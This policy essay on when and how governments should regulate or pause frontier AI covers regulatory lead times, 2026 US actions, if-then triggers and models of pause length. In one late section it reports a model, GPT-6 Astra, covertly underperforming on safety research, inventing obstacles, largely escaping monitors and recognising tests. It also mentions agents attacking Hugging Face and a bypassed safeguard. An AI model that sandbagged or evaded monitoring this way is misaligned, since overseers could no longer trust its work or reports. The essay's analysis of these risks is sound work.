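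Naam prefers to rely on how AI performs on work inside AI companies. He calculates that, for the same models, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those AI can reliably finish in OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than in Google's. A constant gap would matter little to a growth forecast, since it would only delay each milestone by a fixed number of doublings. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is the strongest evidence against a 2027 date, though it covers only a few months and excludes Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

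Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed METR's move toward testing models on such tasks. These tests may be the most useful for the forecast, because a superhuman researcher would have to be good at open-ended work.

The index should also settle the question within a year. If Anthropic's gain was a one-off, its models will still be about 11 months ahead of the old trend in October 2027. If progress continues at 1.9 times the old rate, they will be about 22 months ahead. If AI is speeding up its own development, as the group expects, the gap will be larger.

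## Whether rules should come before the evidence of danger or after it

The AI Futures Project estimates that the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method used. A government that wants rules in place by then has to start writing them before anyone knows which date is right, and it may write the wrong ones. If it waits for clear evidence of danger, a dangerous model may arrive before the rules do.

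The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new and easy to change, people know too little about its "harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

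Collingridge's main examples were nuclear power, pollution and the car, which all spread over decades. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse, partly because it changes so quickly and is so opaque. If testing a model takes three months and a new model comes out every three months, regulators get each model's results only when the next one is out. Uneven progress makes the evidence harder to use, since officials can infer little from a model's success at hacking about whether it could help someone make a virus. When capabilities jump, officials may see no sign of a dangerous ability until a model already has it.

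The effect on control is less clear. Businesses come to depend on AI much faster than they came to depend on cars, and investors soon have a great deal to lose. But a company can within hours switch off a model that runs on its own servers, which no carmaker could do with cars already on the road. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why some technologies have escaped the dilemma. It lists AI among the hard cases because the term covers so many different activities. When lawmakers draw a fixed boundary around such a technology, researchers often work around it, as they did with early bans on cloning and stem-cell research.

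Frontier development is much narrower than AI in general, and in some ways it resembles nuclear power and civil aviation, which the article counts as successes. Engineers could not confidently calculate the risk of a reactor accident, but a few competent organizations ran a small number of plants, and hardly anyone objected to strict safety rules in principle. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies with a few very large data centers, but there is no such agreement about strict rules.

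### The case for waiting

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei uses the dilemma to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter laws sooner. He writes that the company already knew in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but did not know what form these risks would take, how to test for them or how to reduce them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that companies' disclosures would help legislators write more precise rules later.

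*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, cites early rules for cyberspace as examples of over-extension. Bans have historically been more effective, according to the review, but their drafters have to specify the harm they want to avoid, which is hard to do before anyone has seen it.

A rule with the right aim can still go out of date, as is already happening to the training limit drafted by Scher and colleagues. Anthropic tried to allow for this in the legislative framework it published with Amodei's June essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually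 replace the compute threshold with one based on capabilities. Even a yearly review leaves a sizable gap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at one review will take only 3.3 × 10²⁴ by the next.

Amodei thinks the pause that the open letter demanded in March 2023 would have come too early to teach researchers much. But that is a poor objection to preparing for a pause by setting up regulators and a system of outside audits, which the letter also asked governments to do. Even the modest transparency laws that Anthropic thought suitable for 2023 did not pass until 2025 and 2026. If governments had started hiring and training inspectors in 2023, they could have had experienced ones when Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

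### The case for acting first

Regulating pollution after the fact worked tolerably well. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up, and on the whole the cleanup has kept pace with the growth in traffic and industry. But *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if the environment doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage. People who fear losing control of AI expect the harm to be sudden or irreversible.

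*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies can't wait for definitive proof of every risk and should act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, and revise their rules as they learn more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) also recommends regular revision as the default. Revision can fix a badly drafted disclosure rule, but it can't help after an extinction. For extreme risks, the paper would have regulators work through possible disasters in advance.

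Officials also can't count on tests to warn them. Models already scored close to the maximum on many hacking tests before Mythos Preview, so a regulator who watched only those scores would have seen little change when it arrived. METR's time-horizon estimates became unreliable above 16 hours, about where a regulator would most want to rely on them.

Governments have occasionally acted before the evidence of danger was conclusive. The United States suspended funding for experiments that could make lethal flu viruses spread among mammals, even though experts disagreed about whether the risk of catastrophe was real. The suspension was easy to enforce because the government was paying for much of the research. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so the government has no comparable leverage over them.

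Early rules are also easy to repeal, because few voters have seen the danger yet. President Biden's 2023 executive order placed fairly small requirements on AI and cloud companies. President Trump had promised to repeal it and did, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts.

Amodei's views show how quickly a judgment about when to regulate can become outdated. In June he wanted AI regulated like aircraft and thought it was too soon for the tougher measures that a threat to all humanity would warrant. By September he was asking companies to slow down, and in November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use. A legislature that had started work on his June proposal would probably still have been drafting it in November.

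### How early the trigger has to be

If governments have to act before a model is dangerous, they need to know how long before. The answer is the time they need to respond, plus an allowance for a jump:

lead time = time to notice + time to pass a rule + time to enforce it + jump allowance.

Suppose officials take 1 month to notice that a model has reached the trigger, 9 months to pass a rule and 3 months to enforce it. Models keep improving for those 13 months. Adding 7 months leaves room for a jump in ability about the size of Mythos Preview's in hacking. The trigger should then be the level of ability that the trend reaches 20 months before the dangerous level.

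These inputs are illustrative, and the result changes a great deal with them. All the figures below are in months of ordinary progress.

| Assumption | Notice | Pass a rule | Enforce | Jump | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Congress takes two years | 1 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 35 |
| A larger jump | 1 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 26 |
| Progress at 1.9 times the old rate | 2 | 17 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
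| Rule already passed | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Rule already passed and monitoring in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The row for faster progress uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. A legislature takes the same number of months to act however fast AI is improving, so during a 13-month delay AI would progress as much as it did in almost 25 months at the old rate.

Mythos Preview offers a rough check on the starting example. Suppose its hacking ability had been the dangerous level. The model arrived in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend, which would have reached that level in November. A government that started 20 months before November, in March 2025, would have had 13 months before the model arrived, just enough to notice, pass a rule and enforce it.

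Hardly any government would have started in March 2025, when the leading model could complete tasks that took a person about an hour and Trump had been in office for less than two months. With a rule already in place, officials could have waited until December 2025, when the evidence was much stronger.

An early trigger also has drawbacks, because officials would have to forecast AI's abilities further ahead and would more often stop work on models that would never have become dangerous. Cutting the delays is therefore better than simply moving the trigger earlier.

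### What governments did in 2026

The White House responded to Mythos Preview faster than in the starting example. By May 5, about a month after the announcement, it was preparing to vet powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An analysis in Just Security quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, proposing to check them before release "just like an FDA drug".

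Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had phoned to object. Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger the American lead, according to PBS. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early access. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

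The government nevertheless forced two models off the market ten days later. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for everyone in response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

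| Date in 2026 | Event | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access | Starting point |
| June 2 | Trump signs the executive order | About two months after Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | Starting point |
| June 12 | Export controls force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | 3 days after Fable 5's release |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | 19 days after the shutdown |
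| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Starting point |
| Early August | Officials finish the voluntary framework but keep it secret | About four months after Mythos Preview |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar introduce their ban | About two months after the Hugging Face attack |
| Early December | Congress has passed no law on frontier models | About eight months after Mythos Preview |

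An executive order took about two months and an emergency directive took three days, while one bill has still not passed after eight months. Lawmakers have been active, and the Center for American Progress mentions two other recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. But the illustrative figure of nine months to pass a rule now looks optimistic for Congress.

The two-month response to Mythos Preview also depended on Anthropic, which announced what the model could do and kept it from the public while officials worked out what to do. If the developer had been less cautious, hackers could have been using the model during those two months. The order concerns access to models before their release, so it would also have been little help against the Hugging Face attack, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

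The June shutdown was fast because the government already had export-control powers, but it had no agreed standard for using them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and notes that it was not based on formal testing. Anthropic warned that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop new releases across the industry.

The standards came afterwards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The company would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

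Acting quickly without a published standard also gives a president great power over individual companies. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, it limited access at the government's request, and the administration did not approve a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could secretly hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require disclosure and let companies challenge them in court. In October, more than four months after Trump signed the order, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the unpublished framework covered.

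### Triggers agreed in advance

An if-then commitment is a promise by a model's developer or a government to take a stated step if the model reaches a stated level of capability. This lets people argue about the trigger before a model reaches it. In the illustrative calculation, a law that took effect automatically would shorten the lead time from 20 months to 11. It would also have given both sides in June a standard to cite.

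Just Security's analysis treats the June order as the start of such a law, because officials could use the classified benchmark to identify when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold in hacking. But developers do not have to take part, and crossing the threshold does not automatically trigger any action. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train models to pass it, but also harder for outsiders to see whether officials treat companies equally.

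AI companies have made voluntary if-then commitments since 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons.

Companies have also loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. These few cases suggest, but don't establish, that companies keep commitments that involve some expense and inconvenience, and reconsider those that could make them fall behind competitors. Meta's promise to stop development at a critical level of risk belongs to the second group.

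Even a company that means to keep its promise may not know when the condition has been met. For example, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research when Anthropic said it had not. If such a dispute lasts four months instead of one, the lead time rises from 11 months to 14 even with a law in place. A trigger that an outside tester can check would prevent some of this delay, if the law also named the tester whose decision counted.

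Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several options open. A law that takes effect only when models cross a set threshold fits that advice well. It imposes little burden while models stay below the threshold, and legislators can move the threshold if it proves wrong. Halting development is harder to correct because researchers and investors move on to other work.

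### Limits based on breakout time

Even with a trigger, someone must decide how close to danger is too close. A proposal published online in September 2026 bases its answer on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Arms-control experts call this the breakout time. For AI, it would be the time a skilled, well-funded team needs to get from the most capable permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. Governments would set the limit on capability low enough that they could catch such a team before it finished.

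AI models help developers build better models, whereas uranium does not help anyone enrich more uranium, so the last part of the way to a dangerous system may be the quickest. Suppose that 20 months of ordinary progress separate today's models from dangerous ones. If a team covers the first half at the ordinary pace and the second half at twice that pace, with help from its improved models, it takes 10 + 5 = 15 months. If governments let everyone advance to the halfway point, only 5 months of breakout time remain, a third of the total instead of half.

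The proposal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. That estimate could easily be wrong, so the long period is meant to leave governments at least one year to react. If someone leaked a much more efficient training method, the authority in charge could tighten the limit by banning the most capable permitted model or reducing the number of chips that any organization may hold.

The proposal estimates that fully autonomous self-improvement is only one to two years away at the present pace, which means current models are already too advanced. It therefore calls for destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, which would be a rollback and not just a pause. This would gain limited time, because the best open-weight models are about six to eight months behind the frontier and nobody can delete every copy of them. Adding that gap to the original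 estimate gives a breakout time of roughly 1.5 to 2.7 years. To be confident of even two years, governments would probably have to restrict chips as well.

Governments are better placed to restrict chips than to estimate breakout time. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only about 60 of those machines a year. Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but nobody can measure how far a model is from being dangerous, and forecasters using much the same data disagree by more than a year. An agreement could turn the desired breakout time into a cap on chips, which inspectors can count, but governments would have to lower the cap each time better algorithms let a team do more with the same hardware.

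## What a pause of fixed length achieves

A government that knows when to halt development must still decide for how long. Suggested lengths range from Anthropic's 14 days to about five years for Plan A's main pause. A longer pause makes later models safer only if researchers learn something useful during the extra time, and people still face whatever risk existing models pose in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines both effects in one formula.

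### How Gan models the risk

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is concerned with a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. The chance of it in a given month, if it has not happened yet, is roughly

risk per month = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

- *F* is the capability of the best AI. It runs from 0, when AI can do all of a company's software engineering, to 1, when AI beats top human experts in every field.
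- *h*(*F*) is the monthly danger of having AI that capable in use at all.
- d*F*/d*t* is the speed of progress, and *k*(*F*) is the danger of each further step. Multiplied together, they give the monthly danger of moving forward.
- *S* is safety knowledge, which covers methods for aligning, inspecting and testing models. Whenever *S* rises by 0.69, the whole risk halves.

A pause sets d*F*/d*t* to zero, so the danger from moving forward disappears while the pause lasts. The danger from existing models remains, but it shrinks as *S* grows. If the monthly risks add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a risk of 1% a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

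The most important numbers in the formula come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example", and none of the formula's numbers is a measurement. In that example, AI takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict regulation would cut that chance to about 40%.

Gan treats the strict regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that *S* would have to grow at 0.086 a month to produce the drop from 75% to 40%. The formula therefore isn't evidence that a year's pause nearly halves the risk, because Gan assumed that result to get the 0.086. It is more useful for comparing pauses that differ in length, timing and how the time is used.

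Other forecasters start from much lower risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk makes a pause less valuable in absolute terms, but the proportions below stay the same if researchers learn at the same rate.

### What different lengths would gain

This table applies the assumed growth of *S* to five lengths of pause. It also shows how much compute would build up, on Gan's assumption that the total doubles every six months.

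| Length of pause | Later risk multiplied by | Same, if safety research is half as productive | Compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| 90 days | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| Six months | 0.60 | 0.77 | 2 |
| One year | 0.36 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Five years | 0.006 | 0.08 | 1,024 |

Each month of pause removes about 8% of the remaining risk, so a two-week pause makes little difference to the risk, while a year reduces it a great deal. The last row is the least believable because it assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate for five years while the models they study stay the same. Bostrom expects diminishing returns well before then. The row also wouldn't apply to a country pausing alone, since Gan assumes that a rival would catch up in about a year.

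The table leaves out the risk during the pause. At full speed, the monthly risks in Gan's scenario add up to 1.386. A year of safety research multiplies that by 0.356, which leaves 0.493. The year of waiting adds only 0.018, because the first model in the scenario is not very dangerous. The total, 0.511, corresponds to the 40% that Gan started from.

The same calculation for a five-year pause gives a risk of 0.008 from later development and 0.027 from the pause itself, or a 3% chance of catastrophe in total. More than three quarters of the remaining risk would come from models that existed when the pause began. A long pause would do little to reduce that part of the risk unless companies also withdrew their most dangerous models.

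### The compute overhang

These totals also depend on development resuming at its old speed. But companies would probably keep buying chips during a pause to serve their customers, and could switch them to research the day the pause ended. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research.

The next table shows the effects of a pause at the start of the 18 months, calculated from Gan's equations. The calculation assumes that companies put half of their compute into capability research after the pause, as they did before it. The last column includes only the safety knowledge that researchers still have when AI reaches the top-expert level.

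| Length of pause | Time from restart to top-expert AI | Net delay | Final model's risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 17.7 months | 5 days | 0.99 |
| 90 days | 16.1 months | 34 days | 0.91 |
| Six months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months | 0.82 |
| One year | 11.2 months | 5.2 months | 0.64 |
| Five years | 1 month | 43 months | 0.02 |

A one-year pause delays top-expert AI by only 5.2 months because development moves faster after the restart. The faster pace eliminates more than half of the time gained, so researchers have much less safety knowledge by the end than they would have had. After a five-year pause, companies would make 18 months of normal progress in one month.

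That last figure is hard to take literally, because a single large training run can last for weeks or months however many chips a company owns. Gan also leaves out the possibility that compute might grow more slowly during a pause, since investors would have less reason to pay for data centers if no better models were coming. But the assumed growth is not extreme, and Plan A's cap on chip production would allow the same fourfold increase each year.

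In Gan's equations, a fast restart lowers risk because AI spends less time at each dangerous level on the way up, and the speed itself adds no danger. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The year of waiting would add 0.028 to the total risk, and the quicker passage through the later levels would remove 0.201.

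This holds only if a step forward is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a day. The AI Futures Project assumes the opposite when it warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves. Its view seems more plausible, because extra chips do not help a regulator hold hearings faster, and people who have a day to react to a bad test result will miss things they would have caught in a month.

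Governments could prevent much of the problem by also limiting research after the pause. Gan calculates that a company that had waited a year could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and could put much of the rest into safety research. In the version that loses customers the least value while staying under Gan's limit on monthly risk, the company spends 7.5 months on safety research alone. It then gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose about 4% of the value they would have received over five years, but about half of what they would have received in the first two.

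A fixed-term pause loses this advantage if no rules govern what follows. Its end date then matters less than the share of compute that companies may use for capability research afterward.

### Progress without new compute

Halting only large training runs would also let better methods accumulate. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, companies would restart after a one-year pause with four times the compute and methods three times as efficient, equivalent to 12 times the compute. After a five-year pause, they would restart with the equivalent of about 250,000 times the compute.

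METR's study of Anthropic and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 both suggest that methods can advance without unusual growth in compute.

The AI Futures Project suggests enforcing a short pause by requiring companies to spend all of their compute on serving customers. It concedes that engineers would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and that companies might generate training data and store it for later.

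Even so, progress during a real pause would probably be slower than the threefold trend. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the trend comes from a period when they had more of it each year. Under a strict halt they could still think of new methods but would not know which ones worked. Many of the gains might then arrive in the first months after the restart, when companies could run the experiments.

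### When a pause should fall

Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the capability range. In the scenario, AI speeds up its own improvement, so a company crosses that half in the last 3 of the 18 months. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises from about 0.5% at the start to about 70%.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, partly because the risk is higher then and partly because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. But if governments save the pause for those three months, a very dangerous model stays in use during it, and most of the development that new safety knowledge could have protected is already over.

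In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of the total risk of 1.386. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts and reaches zero just before month 16. After that, pausing makes catastrophe more likely.

Gan also tested assumptions more favorable to waiting, using a 12-month pause in which companies move their research compute to safety:

| Assumption | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
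|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes useless | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even with both assumptions, waiting for the best month lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. A government would also have to know that it was in month 9 of 18, and forecasters still disagree by more than a year about when the 18 months will begin. In this scenario, starting a pause somewhat too early has little downside, but starting it two months before the end does harm.

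### Waiting periods and Häggström's 84 days

A waiting period gains less than a pause because researchers lose access only to the newest model. The closest rule in Gan's work is a lag, which lets companies use only models past a certain age for capability research. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of perhaps nine months.

Gan does not calculate the effects of lags as short as Anthropic's 14 days, but the same equations apply to them. A 14-day lag slows research by about 1% at first and by more than 20% near the end, when two weeks of progress make a model much more capable. It delays top-expert AI by about three weeks in total, and a 90-day lag delays it by about three and a half months. Both results fit Lifland's estimate of weeks or months.

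Häggström reaches a more generous figure with simpler arithmetic. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that nothing advances during each 14-day wait. The waits would then delay what he considers a likely catastrophe by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months. He calls these assumptions optimistic and thinks six generations may be far too many.

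The weakest assumption, as Gan knows, is that nothing advances during each wait, because other capability research continues. In his scenario, the real gain is about 21 of the 84 days.

The total delay also grows with the number of generations, up to a point. Twelve generations would give 168 days by Häggström's method, but if new models arrived more often than every 14 days, the waits would overlap and could not simply be added together. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, six generations would give 360 to 540 days, which even Häggström might not call trivial if all progress really stopped.

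His calculation also counts only the extra time people would live before a disaster. If safety research works as well as Gan assumes, an 84-day pause would lower all later risk by about a fifth, and a 21-day pause would lower it by about 6%. Häggström's conclusion that 14 days is far too short holds either way.

A lag can even increase the danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), another paper in Gan's series, points out that slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also exposes people to each level of capability for longer. A lag slows development most near the end, when that exposure is most dangerous, so the extra time is worth having only if researchers learn quickly.

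### Whether time becomes safety

How much researchers learn during a pause depends on both its length and what companies do with the time. Gan compares rules that each delay development by up to a year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule, compared with 75% at full speed. "Expected" refers to Gan's assumed rate of 0.086 a month. At that rate, the lag used for the last row is 21 months.

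| Rule | Safety research a quarter as productive as expected | Half as productive | As expected | 1.5 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 69% | 67% | 63% | 58% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% | 81% | 68% | 55% |

Equally long pauses can leave a 20% or a 63% chance of catastrophe, depending on who gets the compute. The productivity of safety research matters almost as much, and Gan notes that nobody has measured it in terms of risk. Supporters of pacing and of Plan A hope that AI will raise this productivity by doing much of the research.

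The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026). AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

Each of the ten failures could be measured, so an agent could try a method, look at the score and try again. AI has done very well at this kind of work in mathematics. No such score exists for whether a system much smarter than people would stay under control, and a method that makes a small model more honest may not work on a large one.

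Someone also has to decide which ideas deserve the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40 and 60% on a test of that size 19 times out of 20, so even the best model may have had little or no ability to tell which proposal was better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

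If people still have to choose the projects, adding more AI agents can't make up for a short pause. A million agents could finish their experiments in a week and leave a few hundred experts with years of results to read. Most of the gain would depend on how many months the pause gave those experts.

AI may also do the work badly on purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

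If all safety research slowed in the same proportion, a 12-month pause would achieve what Gan expects from a 7.5-month one. Later risk would fall to 52% of its former level instead of 36%. The real loss could be smaller, because the drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks gave reason for doubt. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Research that looks less like wrongdoing might slow less. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause, so it may widen again in the next model.

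There had been signs of trouble when OpenAI launched Astra in September. Transformer reported that the model relied less on written reasoning, which monitors read to find out what a model is doing, than its predecessors did. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that such monitoring has "no good substitute now". Astra also often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its tests less informative.

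Slow research is easier to plan for than research that only appears to succeed. If *S* grows at half the expected rate and everyone knows it, a government can double the length of the pause. If a model produces weak results but passes the tests meant to catch this, the government will wrongly believe that *S* has grown and let the pause end on its fixed date.

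## Whether a pause should end on a date or on a condition

A fixed date ends a pause even if researchers have learned nothing in the meantime. A condition ties the restart to evidence of safety, but someone has to define that evidence, and governments have to sign an agreement with no certain end. Finke compares these and several other options for an agreement in which the NATO states and China would cap the compute used to train a model. Each time the parties met a condition for relaxing the cap, they would raise it, and enough increases would in effect end the agreement.

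In this scenario, no signatory can remotely shut down another's chips. States would keep to the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation. A state that wanted to leave and had no legal way out might cheat.

### Four criteria for a relaxation condition

Finke judges every option on accuracy, verifiability, preservation of national sovereignty, and precedent. A condition is accurate if the parties can meet it only once they have dealt with the risks that led them to sign. It has to stay accurate even as companies that want to restart try to satisfy its wording and people who want the limits to last try to stop them. It is verifiable if everyone can tell from evidence they all trust whether the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI has a realistic way out, and it has precedent if states have used something similar successfully.

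Accuracy matters most in this ranking, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to raise economic growth substantially. Such governments would tolerate intrusive inspections because they are afraid, but they wouldn't want a crude test to prolong the limits needlessly because they expect large benefits.

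| Way of ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
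| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers expert consensus, solutions to technical problems and national plans for coping with advanced AI, all under one set of grades.

Which option scores highest depends on how the criteria are weighted. If low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points and all criteria count equally, a fixed date has the highest total, 9. If the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, preparedness leads with 23 points, and a fixed date gets 19. The paper does not total the scores, but these results show how much the case for a condition depends on putting accuracy first.

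An absence of incidents ranks second, with a weighted score of 21, which is too high. Models below the cap might cause no trouble, but that would be weak evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

A global AI project would let governments balance safety against progress without a race between companies. But if the pause could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

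### The appeal of a date and its drawbacks

Anyone can check whether a date has arrived. A government can agree to a date without trusting a panel of experts that does not exist yet, and the parties can use the time to write a better test. Plan A's dates are less certain, since they are only forecasts of when the world will be ready.

The drawback of an end date is that it arrives whether or not the risk has fallen. Companies that expect governments to let the limits lapse can spend the last year buying chips and collecting data so that they restart at full speed. Governments could ban those preparations too, but a wider ban is harder to enforce. Finke also expects lobbying to concentrate around the deadline, when a single decision determines whether the limits stay in place.

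These problems would remain if a pause ended on a condition. Companies would still prepare for any restart they thought was close, and they would lobby whoever decided whether the condition had been met. But they would know less about when the pause would end, so they would risk paying for idle chips.

Dates are common in treaties, but they usually lead to another decision.

| Treaty | Term | What happened |
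|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years, ending after two years' notice from any party | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea's withdrawal in 2003 is still disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
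| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | No withdrawals, but a Russian president admitted a violation |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Later agreements replaced it |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to five more | Extended once; Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | The United States withdrew twice |
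| Ozone agreements, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | No withdrawals |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | No withdrawals, but no nuclear-armed state joined |

None of these treaties specifies an achievement that would end its limits altogether. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can withdraw. An AI agreement that ends when a condition is met would therefore need a kind of clause that diplomats have hardly ever written.

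### Technical results that a condition could require

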